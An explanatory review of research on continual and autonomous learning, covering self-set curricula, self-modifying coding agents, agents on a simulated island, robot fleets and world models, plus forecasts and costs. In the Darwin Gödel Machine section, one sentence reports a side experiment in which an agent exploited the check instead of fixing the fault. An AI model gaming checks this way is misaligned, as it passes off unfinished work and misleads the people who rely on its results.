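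This is why Dupoux and colleagues expect to need millions of simulated lives. In a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time, a million one-year lives would take 1,000 years on one machine, or a year on 1,000 machines. The simulator would have to produce realistic sights, sounds and objects at that speed. Dupoux and colleagues suggest starting the search in simple, predictable surroundings and making them more varied as the robots improve.

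The architecture has not been implemented, so there are no measurements to judge it by. Some of its parts exist separately, including programs that replay their most surprising memories more often and programs that decide how long to plan before acting. The researchers think that broad autonomous learning is probably decades away, and they warn that internal rewards can drive behaviour that no longer serves their purpose, as happens in addiction.

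### Systems that invent their own exercises

So far the robot has chosen among things it finds in the flat, but other systems create new exercises. An influential early one, POET (2019), paired simulated two-legged walkers with obstacle courses. The program made small changes to the courses, kept those that were neither too easy nor too hard, and tried walkers from one course on another. A walker could thus learn something on one course that let it solve another. In a review of this work, Pantè, Fanti and Capobianco (2026), in *Open-Ended Multi-Agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-Modal LLMs*, object that POET needs a lot of computation and has no clear way to apply what the walkers learned to unseen tasks.

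A learner that sets its own goals needs some measure of "too hard". Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, measures difficulty after the agent has had a chance to practise. In his method, ULEE, one network explores simulated rooms for situations that the agent would find hard to bring about, and another estimates how hard each would be. The program then picks a goal with an estimated difficulty between 0.1 and 0.9. Difficulty here means the failure rate over the last $K$ attempts:

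$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{successes in the last } K \text{ attempts}}{K} .$$

If a robot fails to open a drawer 20 times and then succeeds in 7 of the next 10 attempts, the difficulty with $K = 10$ is 0.3. Counting all 30 attempts would give 0.77 and make the drawer look much less promising than it is.

ULEE's agent trained only on goals it had set itself. Within 20 attempts, it then reached more than twice as many new goals as either random behaviour or DIAYN, an older method that learns a set of distinct skills without outside rewards. But in two of the three benchmarks, it received no reward on 60% of the tasks.

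The results also depended heavily on a human's choice of what could count as a goal. When Pappalardo defined goals by the number of each kind of object in the room, the agent later averaged 0.75 on a door-unlocking test. When he used the room's exact layout instead, it averaged 0.02, about the same as random behaviour.

A moderately difficult exercise can still be useless. For example, a program could spend a year moving a cup 3 cm, then 4 cm, then 5 cm. OMNI is designed to prevent this by using a language model to identify tasks that are both learnable and interesting to a person, and its successor OMNI-EPIC also generates code for new environments. This filter seems sensible, but it brings in human preferences from the language model's training text. OMNI-EPIC also works only in simulators that let a program create environments in code.

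Pantè and colleagues went further by giving the judge a video. Their system, VIP, trains a team of agents in the strategy game StarCraft and uses a video-language model to choose the next task based on a recording of a match. In one case the team had lost every match, so the score alone would have made the task look hopeless. The recording showed the team gaining a clear advantage and then losing to the last enemy. VIP kept the same task, and the win rate rose to about 80%.

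The researchers then gave each team the same amount of further training on three unfamiliar battles. The table shows the final win rates.

| How the earlier tasks were chosen | 10 Marines against 11 (%) | 3 Stalkers against 4 Zealots (%) | 3 Stalkers and 5 Zealots on each side (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier training | 40 | 4 | 16 |
| At random | 49 | 0 | 59 |
| By the model, from text only | 51 | 0 | 21 |
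| By the model, from video and text | 53 | 84 | 76 |

Video made a large difference in the second and third battles but hardly any in the first. VIP could choose only from 12 training maps and a set of difficulty levels that people had supplied. Training with settings that people had tuned separately for each battle beat VIP on two of the three, but the tuning took about 100 times as many simulated steps per battle as VIP's entire sequence of tasks.

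### Agents that rewrite their own code

An agent can also improve the program that surrounds its language model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues test each change instead.

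The program started with a simple coding agent, a frozen language model with one tool for running commands and another for editing files. In each round, the program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent analyses the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code. The new version joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, because a poor version can lead to a good one. The best agent's line of descent included two drops in score.

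After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the share of problems solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repair tasks in Python. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned, for example, to replace a few lines instead of a whole file, and to try several solutions and choose the best. Progress was weaker when the original agent made all the changes, or when the program kept only the latest version.

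The SWE-bench figure needs some caution. Zhang and colleagues thought that language models had probably seen the benchmark's problems in training, and OpenAI confirmed this for some problems in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions.

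Memorised answers can't easily explain the whole rise, because the first and last agents used the same frozen model, though better tools might have helped that model use what it had memorised. The most convincing evidence of a general improvement is that the best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about double the starting agent's 14.2%, without having practised on it.

The machine could not change its model's weights, the tests or the rules for choosing parents. People had therefore decided what counted as success. In a side experiment, one agent exploited the check instead of fixing the fault.

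### Thirty hours without a task

Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, removed the tests as well. They put 13 copies of an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7, each alone on an identical simulated island, for 30 hours. The instructions described the agent as curious and easily bored but gave it no task. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Every hour the program cleared the agent's conversation and put the objects back, but kept the agent's written notes.

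The agents stacked towers, spelled names with cubes, set up bowling pins and tested how objects fly. To find out whether the agents had learned anything, Cloos and colleagues then gave them four one-hour tasks and compared them with 13 agents that had no notes.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Without experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
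| Put objects on the highest point | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the highest point | 10 of 13 agents | Fewer than half |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The agents' weights never changed, so what they learned must have been stored in their notes. One agent's notes said that throwing the rock hard creates extra cubes. When the researchers erased every mention of this trick, the agent built two towers on average instead of six. Six agents had also discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, which the island's designers hadn't known. When this was erased from one agent's notes, it took 19 minutes to land a block on the highest point instead of 60 seconds.

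Notes can preserve mistakes just as well. One agent had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and had to throw them. It built taller towers after the researchers deleted this note. Another agent never recorded how to jump onto a platform and didn't stand on one in 30 hours. It spent 25 of those hours making pictures from cubes, with a new subject each time. An agent can thus keep doing different things while its abilities barely grow.

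The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn useful things without a task. It doesn't show that play teaches more than set exercises would in 30 hours, because no group did such exercises. The language model had also learned about bowling, constellations and controlled experiments from text before the experiment began, whereas a learner that started from raw video would have no such ideas to draw on.

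### Simulated worlds and real sensors

None of these experiments uses an uncurated stream from the physical world. The agents on the island receive a text that lists the exact position, shape and colour of every object. ULEE's agent receives symbols for a 5-by-5 patch of floor, and the Darwin Gödel Machine works with code and test logs. Hou and colleagues' maze comes closer, with 160-by-120-pixel colour images, but a simulator draws them and the researchers added the noise deliberately. VIP's judge receives video of a game, which always shows the battle from a convenient angle. Dupoux and colleagues note that researchers have applied intrinsic rewards to video games but that uses in robotics remain limited.

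Simulators also supply things that a home doesn't. ULEE's program can read the complete state of the room, so it can always check whether the agent has reached a goal. The household robot would have to judge from its own camera and touch sensors whether the cupboard is properly shut. That may be hard to do well, since the OMNI-EPIC team tried judging success with video-language models and found them too unreliable, according to Pantè and colleagues. The island also puts everything back each hour, including the ring that one agent threw into the sea.

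An agent can also practise much faster in a simulator than on a physical robot. Pappalardo trained his agent for up to 5 billion steps, which would take a robot 158 years at one step per second, and its results were still improving.

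## Learning by acting: robots in real workplaces

Practice on a physical robot is slow, but it can teach things that a simulator leaves out. A simulator contains only the causes and effects that its programmers thought of. Video records real causes and effects, but it shows only what people happened to do in front of the camera.

### What acting adds to watching

Suppose the household robot has watched the kitchen but never acted in it. Someone is there 20% of the time, always with the light on, and has the kettle on for half that time. When the kitchen is empty, both are off. In the robot's recordings, the kettle is on half the time when the light is on and never when it is off. A network trained on these recordings will learn, correctly, that the light is a good sign that the kettle is on. From the recordings alone, it can't rule out that the light switches on the kettle.

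The robot can find out by working the light switch itself at random moments. Statisticians write $do(\text{light on})$ for an intervention like this, and the result differs from the one in the recordings:

$$P(\text{kettle on} \mid \text{light on}) = 0.5, \qquad P(\text{kettle on} \mid do(\text{light on})) = 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 0.1 .$$

The kettle is also on 10% of the time when the robot switches the light off at random, so the light has no effect on the kettle. The timing has to be random because a robot that switched on the light only when it heard someone in the kitchen would get the misleading 50% again.

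Acting also lets the robot collect data it lacks. For example, a cupboard door may stick because a hinge has dropped or because the latch catches. A hundred videos of people tugging at the door could fit both explanations, but the robot might find out which is right by lifting the door once as it opens. An intrinsic reward could lead a robot to try this, though in the experiments below people choose the tasks.

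A robot that acts also sees its own mistakes, which skilled people rarely make when they demonstrate a task. If a robot has a 1% chance of making an unrecoverable error at each step, it gets through 100 steps without one only 37% of the time. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) name this build-up of errors as a weakness of imitation and add that a robot that only imitates can at best match its demonstrations.

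Learning by acting takes time and causes wear and breakage. Showing that a change has raised a robot's success rate from 80% to 90% takes roughly 100 attempts before the change and 100 after it. At four minutes per attempt, that is more than 13 hours of work for one robot. An attempt can also crack a door or smash a glass, and then the robot can't simply try again.

### A fleet that learns from its own successes

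Robots can save time by practising in large numbers at once and sharing what they learn. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, Chao Yu, Shu'ang Yu and colleagues (2026) did this with up to 96 two-armed robots, an approach they call Collective Experience Learning. The robots worked at tables at a single data-collection site, so the setting was more like a very large laboratory than a customer's workplace.

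The robots start with a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images, joint positions and a written instruction such as "Pack the phone" into movements. People first demonstrate each task by operating the robots remotely, and the model learns to imitate them. Then the robots try the task while operators watch, take over when something goes wrong, and add their corrections to the training data. Across five tasks, demonstrations alone gave an average success rate of 36.3%, and adding these corrections raised it to 81.0%.

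From then on, people supply no more movements. The robots repeat a cycle:

1. Each robot attempts the task, and an operator marks the attempt as a success or a failure. Recent successes go into a shared store.
2. When an attempt fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end.
3. It searches the successful attempts of all the robots for the ten stretches that most resemble this clip.
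4. It trains the shared model to imitate the successful movements, with more weight on the stretches it has just found.
5. The updated model goes back to the robots, which carry on working throughout.

Suppose a robot is closing the phone box and the lid topples over. The program finds recordings in which other robots had the lid at a similar angle and managed to put it on. During training, the model then imitates those movements more often and never imitates the failed ones.

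To compare recordings, the program describes each frame by a list $z$ that combines features of the images with the positions of the joints. If the failed clip has $M$ frames and frame $i$ matches frame $p_i$ of a successful attempt, the cost of the match is

$$c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1} \lVert z_i^{\text{fail}} - z_{p_i}^{\text{success}} \rVert .$$

Each $p_i$ must be one or two frames later than the previous one, so the successful stretch can be up to twice as long as the failed clip. The program looks for the best match and adds one second of movement before and after it.

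It then updates the training weight $w_i$ of every one-second piece of successful movement:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\, w_i + (\text{share of the piece inside each retrieved stretch, added up}) .$$

A new piece starts with a weight of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside one retrieved stretch, its weight rises to 1.44, while the weight of a piece outside every stretch drops to 0.44. The program will then train on the first piece about three times as often as the second. The factor of 0.88 gradually reduces the influence of old failures, so training focuses on the model's current weaknesses.

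Yu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to concentrate on weak points. In a simplified model, a task has several stages, and stage $k$ fails with probability $\phi_k$. The whole task succeeds with probability

$$J = \prod_k (1-\phi_k) .$$

They show that one more successful example from stage $k$ raises $J$ by an amount proportional to $\phi_k^2$. One factor of $\phi_k$ arises because a stage that fails often has more effect on the final result, and the other because an example changes the model less when the model already handles that stage well. An extra example from a stage that fails 30% of the time therefore raises $J$ nine times as much as one from a stage that fails 10% of the time. They assume that learning one stage leaves the others unchanged, which isn't true of a real network.

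The search can also lead the program to practise the wrong stage. If a robot puts the charger in crookedly and the lid fails to close two minutes later, the last three seconds show the lid, so the program may practise closing the lid instead of inserting the charger.

### What 96 robots achieved

Yu and colleagues tested each final model 120 times, on two robots that had contributed no training data. The last column gives the success rate of six people who did the same tasks by remote control.

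| Task | Robots in training | After demonstrations (%) | After corrections (%) | After fleet learning (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging flowers | 16 | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 16 | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 82.5 |
| Plugging in a charger | 16 | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 71.7 |
| Assembling a stool | 32 | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 83.3 |
| Packing a phone | 96 | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 75.0 |

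On phone packing, the number of successes rose from 95 to 118 out of 120, far too large an increase to be chance. On the flower task it rose by only one, which is too small a change to support a conclusion. The robots' lead over people is less impressive than it looks, because working two arms by remote control is awkward and the six operators' success rates on phone packing ranged from 25% to 95%.

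Fleet learning improved the success rate on phone packing only in larger fleets. The rate fell from 79.2% to 50.8% with 4 robots and to 70.8% with 8, but rose to 86.7% with 16 and kept rising as the fleet grew to 96 robots. Yu and colleagues suggest that a small fleet collects too few kinds of success to match its failures. Every robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets also collected more data, and the experiment can't separate the effect of fleet size from that of more data. It therefore leaves open whether a household robot could make up for working alone by practising for longer.

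The search through past successes was also essential. With 16 robots, training on all successes equally gave 64.2%, which is worse than no further training, so evidently a robot can't improve just by imitating whatever has worked.

The 96-robot run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch, and produced 9,834 attempts. One robot working nonstop would have needed about four weeks to make as many. A fault occurred somewhere in the fleet every 22 minutes on average. Most faults began in computers or the network, and some in joints, batteries or sensors. In one case, a machine ran out of memory and stopped four robots. The control program restarted only the affected robots, and the fleet lost only 1.3% of its time to faults. According to a replay of the recorded timings, the fleet would have collected only a third as many attempts if every robot had waited for the slowest before each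 update.

### Learning from bad movements as well

Collective Experience Learning uses failures only to search for successes. RECAP, which Amin and colleagues developed at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, also trains on the failed movements but labels them as bad.

For this it needs a second network that looks at the scene and estimates how long the robot still needs to finish. Suppose the estimate is 60 seconds, and two seconds later it is 50. The robot has used 2 seconds and come 10 seconds closer to the end, so the movement has an advantage of

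$$60 - (2 + 50) = 8 \text{ seconds}.$$

If the second estimate had been 65, the advantage would have been −7. The program labels movements with a high advantage as good and the rest as bad. It then trains the robot's model on all of them, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is working, the program always sets the label to "good".

RECAP also starts from human data, with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many kinds of robot. For each new task, people add demonstrations, mark the outcome of every attempt and sometimes step in with corrections. Amin and colleagues report that the method more than doubled the amount of work done per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. Their robots made espresso for 13 hours, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours and assembled boxes for real packaging in a factory. These results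 are better evidence about real workplaces than the 96-robot run, although they don't show how the robots would perform over months.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, trained one model for eight tasks, whereas Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task. Four tasks involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes, which take three to five minutes each. The model first learned from 652.5 hours of stored recordings, of which 336.6 were demonstrations. Then 16 robots practised for four hours, which gave about 60 hours of new data. Human operators took over when they saw a robot needed correcting.

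The robots' program trains a critic, a network that estimates how good a movement is in a given situation. The only reward is 1 for finishing the task, and it comes thousands of steps after the first movement, so the critic has to learn the value of earlier movements by working backwards from the end. It estimates a movement's value from the value of the situation that follows, and it estimates that situation's value from the movements the robots have tried there.

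Averaging the critic's ratings of those movements would be too pessimistic. Suppose the robots have tried ten movements with a full teapot, and the critic rates seven of them at 0.2 and three at 0.9. The average is 0.41, although the robot could choose one of the three good movements. Wang and colleagues' program therefore keeps the whole distribution of ratings and uses a high quantile as the situation's value. At the 80% level, the value is 0.9. When the ratings are widely spread, the program lowers the level to avoid false optimism. At 60%, the value would be only 0.2.

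| Training | Average score, all eight tasks | Average score, four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Critic, stored recordings only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Critic, with four hours of practice | 0.95 | 0.91 |

The 0.95 that Wang and colleagues call a success rate includes partial credit on the long tasks. Evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0 points and averaged the steps. A robot that completes seven of eight steps but spills the tea on the last one scores 0.875. If a task had seven steps and each succeeded independently 91% of the time, all seven would succeed in about half of the attempts. These scores therefore can't be compared with the 98.3% for phone packing, where every step had to succeed.

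During practice, half of each training batch came from the older recordings, so the method includes replay. Scores on the grocery tasks stayed high while scores on the long tasks improved. This is encouraging, but four hours of practice is not a demanding test of forgetting.

It is also too early to say which of the three methods is best. Both newer papers report that their method beat RECAP, but each team used its own adaptation of RECAP. For phone packing, Yu and colleagues gave RECAP about 1,400 recordings and a single round of improvement, while their own method used 9,834 attempts. AgiBot, which makes the robots, took part in both projects. An independent comparison with equal data would be more convincing.

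### Watching first and acting second

Robots could need less practice if they learned most of what they know from video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) tested this in *V-JEPA 2* with more than 1 million hours of internet video and less than 62 hours of recordings from robot arms.

The first stage works like a masked autoencoder, except that the network predicts a description of each hidden part of the video instead of its pixels. If $x$ is the video with parts hidden and $y$ is the full video, the error is

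$$\lVert P(E(x)) - \bar{E}(y) \rVert_1 ,$$

where $E$ is the network that describes video, $P$ fills in the missing descriptions, and $\bar{E}$ is a slowly changing copy of $E$. A network that predicted pixels would have to guess the position of every leaf on a tree. A description can leave the leaves out and keep the path of a moving ball. *World Models* (2026), a survey, presents this as a move away from reconstructing every detail towards learning what is predictable and relevant.

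If $E$ gave every video the same description, $P$ could predict it perfectly and the error would be zero, but the network would have learned nothing about the videos. To prevent this, the program makes no corrections through $\bar{E}$, which follows $E$ slowly.

In the second stage, which adds actions, the program freezes $E$ and trains a new network of 300 million weights on the robot recordings to predict the description of the next frame from the frames so far and the arm's movement. A robot can then plan with this network. It receives a picture of the goal, compares the predicted results of possible movements, and carries out the one that should bring it closest to the goal. After each movement, it looks again and replans.

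Assran and colleagues tried this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the data. Using one ordinary camera, the arms grasped unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere, without a reward or any training on the task. Earlier models that predict whole video frames from actions had shown only limited results on real robots, perhaps partly because generating a video for every plan takes so much computing.

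These tasks are simpler than packing a phone. People also had to supply intermediate goals as pictures, so the network did not work out that it must grasp a cup before moving it. The arms learned nothing from their own attempts because training had already ended. In this design, the robot learns from video what the world looks like and how it moves, and from robot recordings what its own movements do. It would still need practice like the fleet's to get better at a task it does badly.

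The video was also curated. The largest source held about 1.4 million hours from YouTube, which the researchers filtered to resemble four smaller collections of human activity. Filtering raised the average score on six recognition tests by only 1.4 points. Three of those tests came from the same collections that guided the filter, so uncurated video may be more useful for training than the comparison suggests.

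### What people still do

The table compares how much the four systems depend on people.

| | Yu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Amin and colleagues | Assran and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the tasks | People | People | People | People, with pictures of the goal |
| Data from before the robots' own practice | Demonstrations and corrections | 652.5 hours, about half of it demonstrations | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations | Internet video and under 62 hours of robot recordings |
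| Human corrections during practice | None | When needed | Sometimes | No practice |
| A success label for each attempt | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Yu and colleagues' robots needed the least help while they practised, but they still kept people busy. Outside the lunch break, the fleet finished 24 attempts a minute, so the operators between them had to judge one every two and a half seconds. People also had to empty the phone box and put everything back after each attempt, watch for danger and repair broken hardware. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were moving. Faults caused very little of the idle time, and much of the rest was probably spent waiting for a reset.

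The fleet took over part of one of the five decisions that make learning autonomous, the choice of data. A model with different weaknesses would fail at different moments and train on different successes, so the choice of data depends on what the machine has learned. People chose the tasks, set the objective of imitating successful movements, decided when to stop and defined success. There was little to decide about the order of exercises, since each model had only one task.

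The success labels may be the easiest human input to replace. Each is a single yes or no for several minutes of movement. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a network that predicts the remaining steps also detects success, so that robots can practise with little supervision. But a faulty detector would do more harm than an occasional careless operator, because the robots would imitate any failed attempts it accepted as successes.

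Whether a robot can reset its surroundings between attempts depends on the task. The household robot can close the cupboard after opening it, so it could practise both tasks in alternation for hours. Brewing tea uses up the leaves, so a person has to restock them.

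## How close such systems are

Every part of the household robot's learning already works somewhere, though usually in a narrower setting than a home. The table lists a leading demonstration of each part as of late 2026 and the work it still requires from people.

| Part | What is automated | Scale so far | What people still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from ordered video | One pass through unshuffled video, with results close to shuffled training | 95 hours of city walks, 86 million weights | Pick the footage, set the frame rate |
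| Combining senses | Linking words to pictures, mostly for familiar objects | Up to 863 hours of infant video | Transcribe and clean the speech |
| Keeping old knowledge | Repeated updates to a commercial coding model, with a test before each release | New weights as often as every five hours | Define the reward and repair it when the model exploits it |
| Choosing data and goals | Agents that set their own exercises | Billions of steps in simulated rooms, 30 hours on a simulated island | Build the world, define what can count as a goal |
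| Learning by acting | Robots that improve from their own successes | 96 robots for one working day | Choose and demonstrate the task, judge each attempt, reset the table |

Each row comes from a different system, and conditions that help one part can be bad for another. For example, StreamMAE needs a changing view, which it would not get if the robot chose to spend an hour on one cupboard. The robot fleet relied on thousands of successes at a single task, whereas a robot that sets its own goals might succeed two or three times at each of a hundred tasks. A team that combined the five parts would probably have to redesign several of them.

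### Three forecasts under one name

Forecasts of continual learning run from "essentially solved" to "decades away", largely because people are forecasting different things.

The forecasts with short timelines concern narrow systems that learn after release. Baseten (2026), a company that runs AI models for businesses, considers the problem essentially solved for tasks with a fixed prompt and a well-defined output, such as extracting data from documents. It argues that remembering gets harder as the range of things to remember grows, so a specialised model has less knowledge that an update could erase. Baseten has a commercial interest in this view, but the nightly retraining and five-hourly updates described earlier support it. Such systems are already in use, although people still define what counts as success.

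It is harder to build a general assistant that learns a user's job over several months, as a new colleague does, and keeps its other abilities. In a 2025 blog post, Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of this ability a "huge huge problem" and predicted that nobody would solve it within the next few years, according to the publication Transformer. Patel compared working with today's models to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt and then writing instructions for the next student, so that no student ever practises. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any office job as easily as a person does. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, agreed on Patel's podcast that this is an obstacle. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a human is 5 to 20 years away.

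Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said in the same year that continual learning may be another problem that is "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted that someone would solve it "in a satisfying way" in 2026. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) likewise suggested that widely deployed continual learners might arrive soon, because so many researchers had turned to the subject. *When Memories Get Good* argues that saved notes could become a useful form of continual learning over 2026 and 2027 without any theoretical breakthrough, because newer models are better at ignoring irrelevant notes and at finding details in a long context.

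Patel and the optimists therefore disagree partly about whether notes are enough. They may be enough for an office job, where much of what a new colleague learns, such as who approves invoices, is already in words. Patel's saxophone example better fits what a household robot learns by touch.

The longest forecast is for general agents that learn from raw sensory input and choose their own goals. Dupoux and colleagues write that "fully autonomous, broad scope learning systems" are "probably decades away". They regard current methods for adapting a model during use as minor variations on a rigid system, compared with a child who learns a whole language. Their reasons are mostly practical, and the main one is the difficulty of searching over whole simulated lifetimes. To judge success, they suggest comparing how many attempts a system and a person need to learn an unfamiliar video game, or how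 many hours of speech each needs to learn a language.

Amodei and Dupoux's group can both be right, because an assistant that remembers a year of office work would satisfy Amodei but be of little interest to Dupoux's group. But Dupoux's group offers no calculation for "decades", so it is best read as an informed guess about how many unsolved problems remain.

### How the prediction for 2026 turned out

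Douglas's prediction has no agreed test, because he didn't say what would count as satisfying. Read strictly, it requires a general model that keeps adding knowledge and skills to its weights without losing others, and no such model had been shown publicly by December 2026. In the experiment with 20 invented facts, the best method kept fewer than half of the earlier ones usable. DonanımHaber's *Google'dan yapay zekâlarda devrim yaratabilecek yeni öğrenme yöntemi*, a November report on Google's proposal for a "sleep" phase, still lists catastrophic forgetting as one of the main obstacles. During that phase, the model moves recent knowledge into newly added modules and practises on examples it generates, so it grows with every round unless modules are removed or merged.

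There has been more progress on single updates. Synapse, a method from Georgia Tech, uses a second language model to turn new events into articles, questions and sample answers, then trains the first model on them, according to Inc. Russia. On invented events set between 2030 and 2035, Google's open model Gemma 3 reached 79% accuracy with Synapse, compared with 54% with an alternative method. Looking facts up in a database still worked better for exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed. Synapse had not yet been tested on a continuous flow of real news, where forgetting would have more time to build up.

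On a looser reading, a system may learn by keeping notes or using a long context, and this kind of learning has been measured directly. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models improve with experience on six kinds of work, including software, sales forecasts and disease outbreaks. In one task, a model answers 40 questions about a database whose tables have unhelpful names and whose prices are sometimes in cents and sometimes in dollars. It may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the fraction of those queries it doesn't use. If it needs 12 queries at first and 3 later, its reward rises from 0.2 to 0.8. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the model has learned becomes wrong.

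To separate learning from general ability, the researchers also ran each system on every question without its earlier experience. If $\bar r^{\text{sf}}$ is the average reward with experience, $\bar r^{\text{sl}}$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible average, the gain is

$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r^{\text{sf}} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r^{\text{sl}}} .$$

The best system used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and kept the whole history in its context. Its gain from experience was 25.4% of the possible improvement, about the same as going from 0.40 to 0.55 when the maximum score is 1. With a notepad instead of the full history, the same model gained 18.2%. ACE, a more elaborate system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run, at $62.80 for the full benchmark. Models' early mistakes often persisted even after feedback contradicted them.

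The maximum may be unreachable on some tasks, so 25.4% doesn't mean that a perfect learner would do four times as well. Asawa and colleagues published in June, and the models they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, now have successors that may well score higher. Still, researchers were treating the problem as open in the autumn. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests whether agents reuse experience in professional work. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has 268 tasks for simulated robots, in which an agent practises two basic tasks and then attempts a harder one. The agent either keeps the practice in its context or writes a short summary of what it learned, and neither method changes its weights.

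The prediction therefore looks too early if read strictly and partly right if read loosely. We can't be completely sure from the public record, because an AI company could have a better method that it hasn't announced. Douglas also said that robotics would start working much faster than people expected. The robot fleet's results fit that, at least for single tasks that people chose.

### Learning from experience instead of human data

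David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, give a reason to expect such learners that doesn't depend on progress in 2026. In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they argue that a model trained on human text is limited by what people already know, and that good text is running out. They say agents should instead learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions, with rewards that come from the world rather than from a person's opinion of an answer. For example, an agent that helps someone get fitter could be rewarded based on measurements such as resting heart rate and sleep.

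Their main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated around 100 million more during training. A proof checker established with certainty whether each attempt was valid and fed the result back to the program.

This is strong evidence that experience can take a system beyond its human data when results are easy to check, but weaker evidence that it can do so in a home. Nothing in a kitchen can check ten thousand attempts at making tea in an hour, and a heart rate can fall because someone exercised or because they were ill. The essay also gives no particular reason to use raw sensor data. An agent that works only with code and mathematics would have the kind of experience Silver and Sutton describe without a camera.

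Dupoux and colleagues accept the concern about human data but give observation a larger role, because learning by trial and error alone takes a great many attempts.

Researchers on both sides of this argument have now founded companies. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which aims to build a system that learns from its own experience without relying on human data. LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which works on world models. The best-known results behind their ideas predate the companies. Silver's program AlphaZero learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and LeCun worked at Meta on V-JEPA 2, a video network used to plan simple movements for robot arms. These results support the two approaches, but AlphaZero learned games with exact rules and a clear winner, and V-JEPA 2 stopped learning before it was used to control an arm.

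Companies with narrower aims, such as Physical Intelligence, AgiBot and Cursor, have shown more so far, but all three still depend on people to choose the tasks and decide what counts as success.

### How much data and computing it would take

A shortage of raw data is unlikely to limit the robot. If each image takes 256 tokens, a camera running at 25 images a second produces 6,400 tokens a second, or 553 million a day. At that rate, the camera would take about 30 years to produce as many tokens as the 6 trillion in Olmo 3's main training mix. But most of the camera's tokens would describe the same few rooms, so their number is a poor measure of how much there is to learn.

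Children learn from far fewer hours of visual experience than the largest video models. A child who is awake for an average of 11 hours a day has had about 8,000 waking hours by the age of two. V-JEPA 2 trained on more than a million hours of video, roughly 125 times as much. BabyView has 868 hours of recordings, about a ninth of a two-year-old's waking hours, with an average of roughly 26 hours per child.

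BabyZWM learned a good deal about depth and moving objects from 132 hours of one child's life, under 2% of the two-year total, so the amount of recording doesn't seem to be the main limit on those abilities. For words, the models may have had too little speech to learn from, since a word that occurs 20 times would occur 180 times in nine times as much speech.

The cost of learning from the camera depends on the size of the model. By a common rule of thumb, running a network takes about 2 arithmetic operations per weight for each token, while running and updating it takes about 6. The figures in the table are for a model with 30 billion weights, on data-centre processors assumed to sustain 400 trillion operations a second and cost $2 an hour.

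| Images per second | Tokens per day | Running only, per day | Running and updating, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 million | $1.84 | $5.53 |
| 25 | 553 million | $46 | $138 |

If the program uses each image once, continuous updating costs three times as much as running the model. If it used each image about 500 times, as StreamMAE does, learning from even one image a second would cost nearly $2,800 a day.

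Memory adds to the cost. Running the model takes about 60 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on one large processor. Ordinary training also stores the gradients, a more precise copy of the weights and two running averages per weight, for a total of about 480 gigabytes. That takes at least six 80-gigabyte processors, or $288 a day, even when the camera records nothing new. Training only small added modules takes much less memory, but the model learns less.

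A provider of general assistants has a related problem. It can keep the price of each answer low by running one set of weights for thousands of users at once. If every user's model learned separately, the provider would have to store and load a different set for each person. One shared model that learned from everybody would have a small cost per user, but it would have to reconcile what thousands of people taught it. Notes avoid both problems, which helps explain why companies have relied on them.

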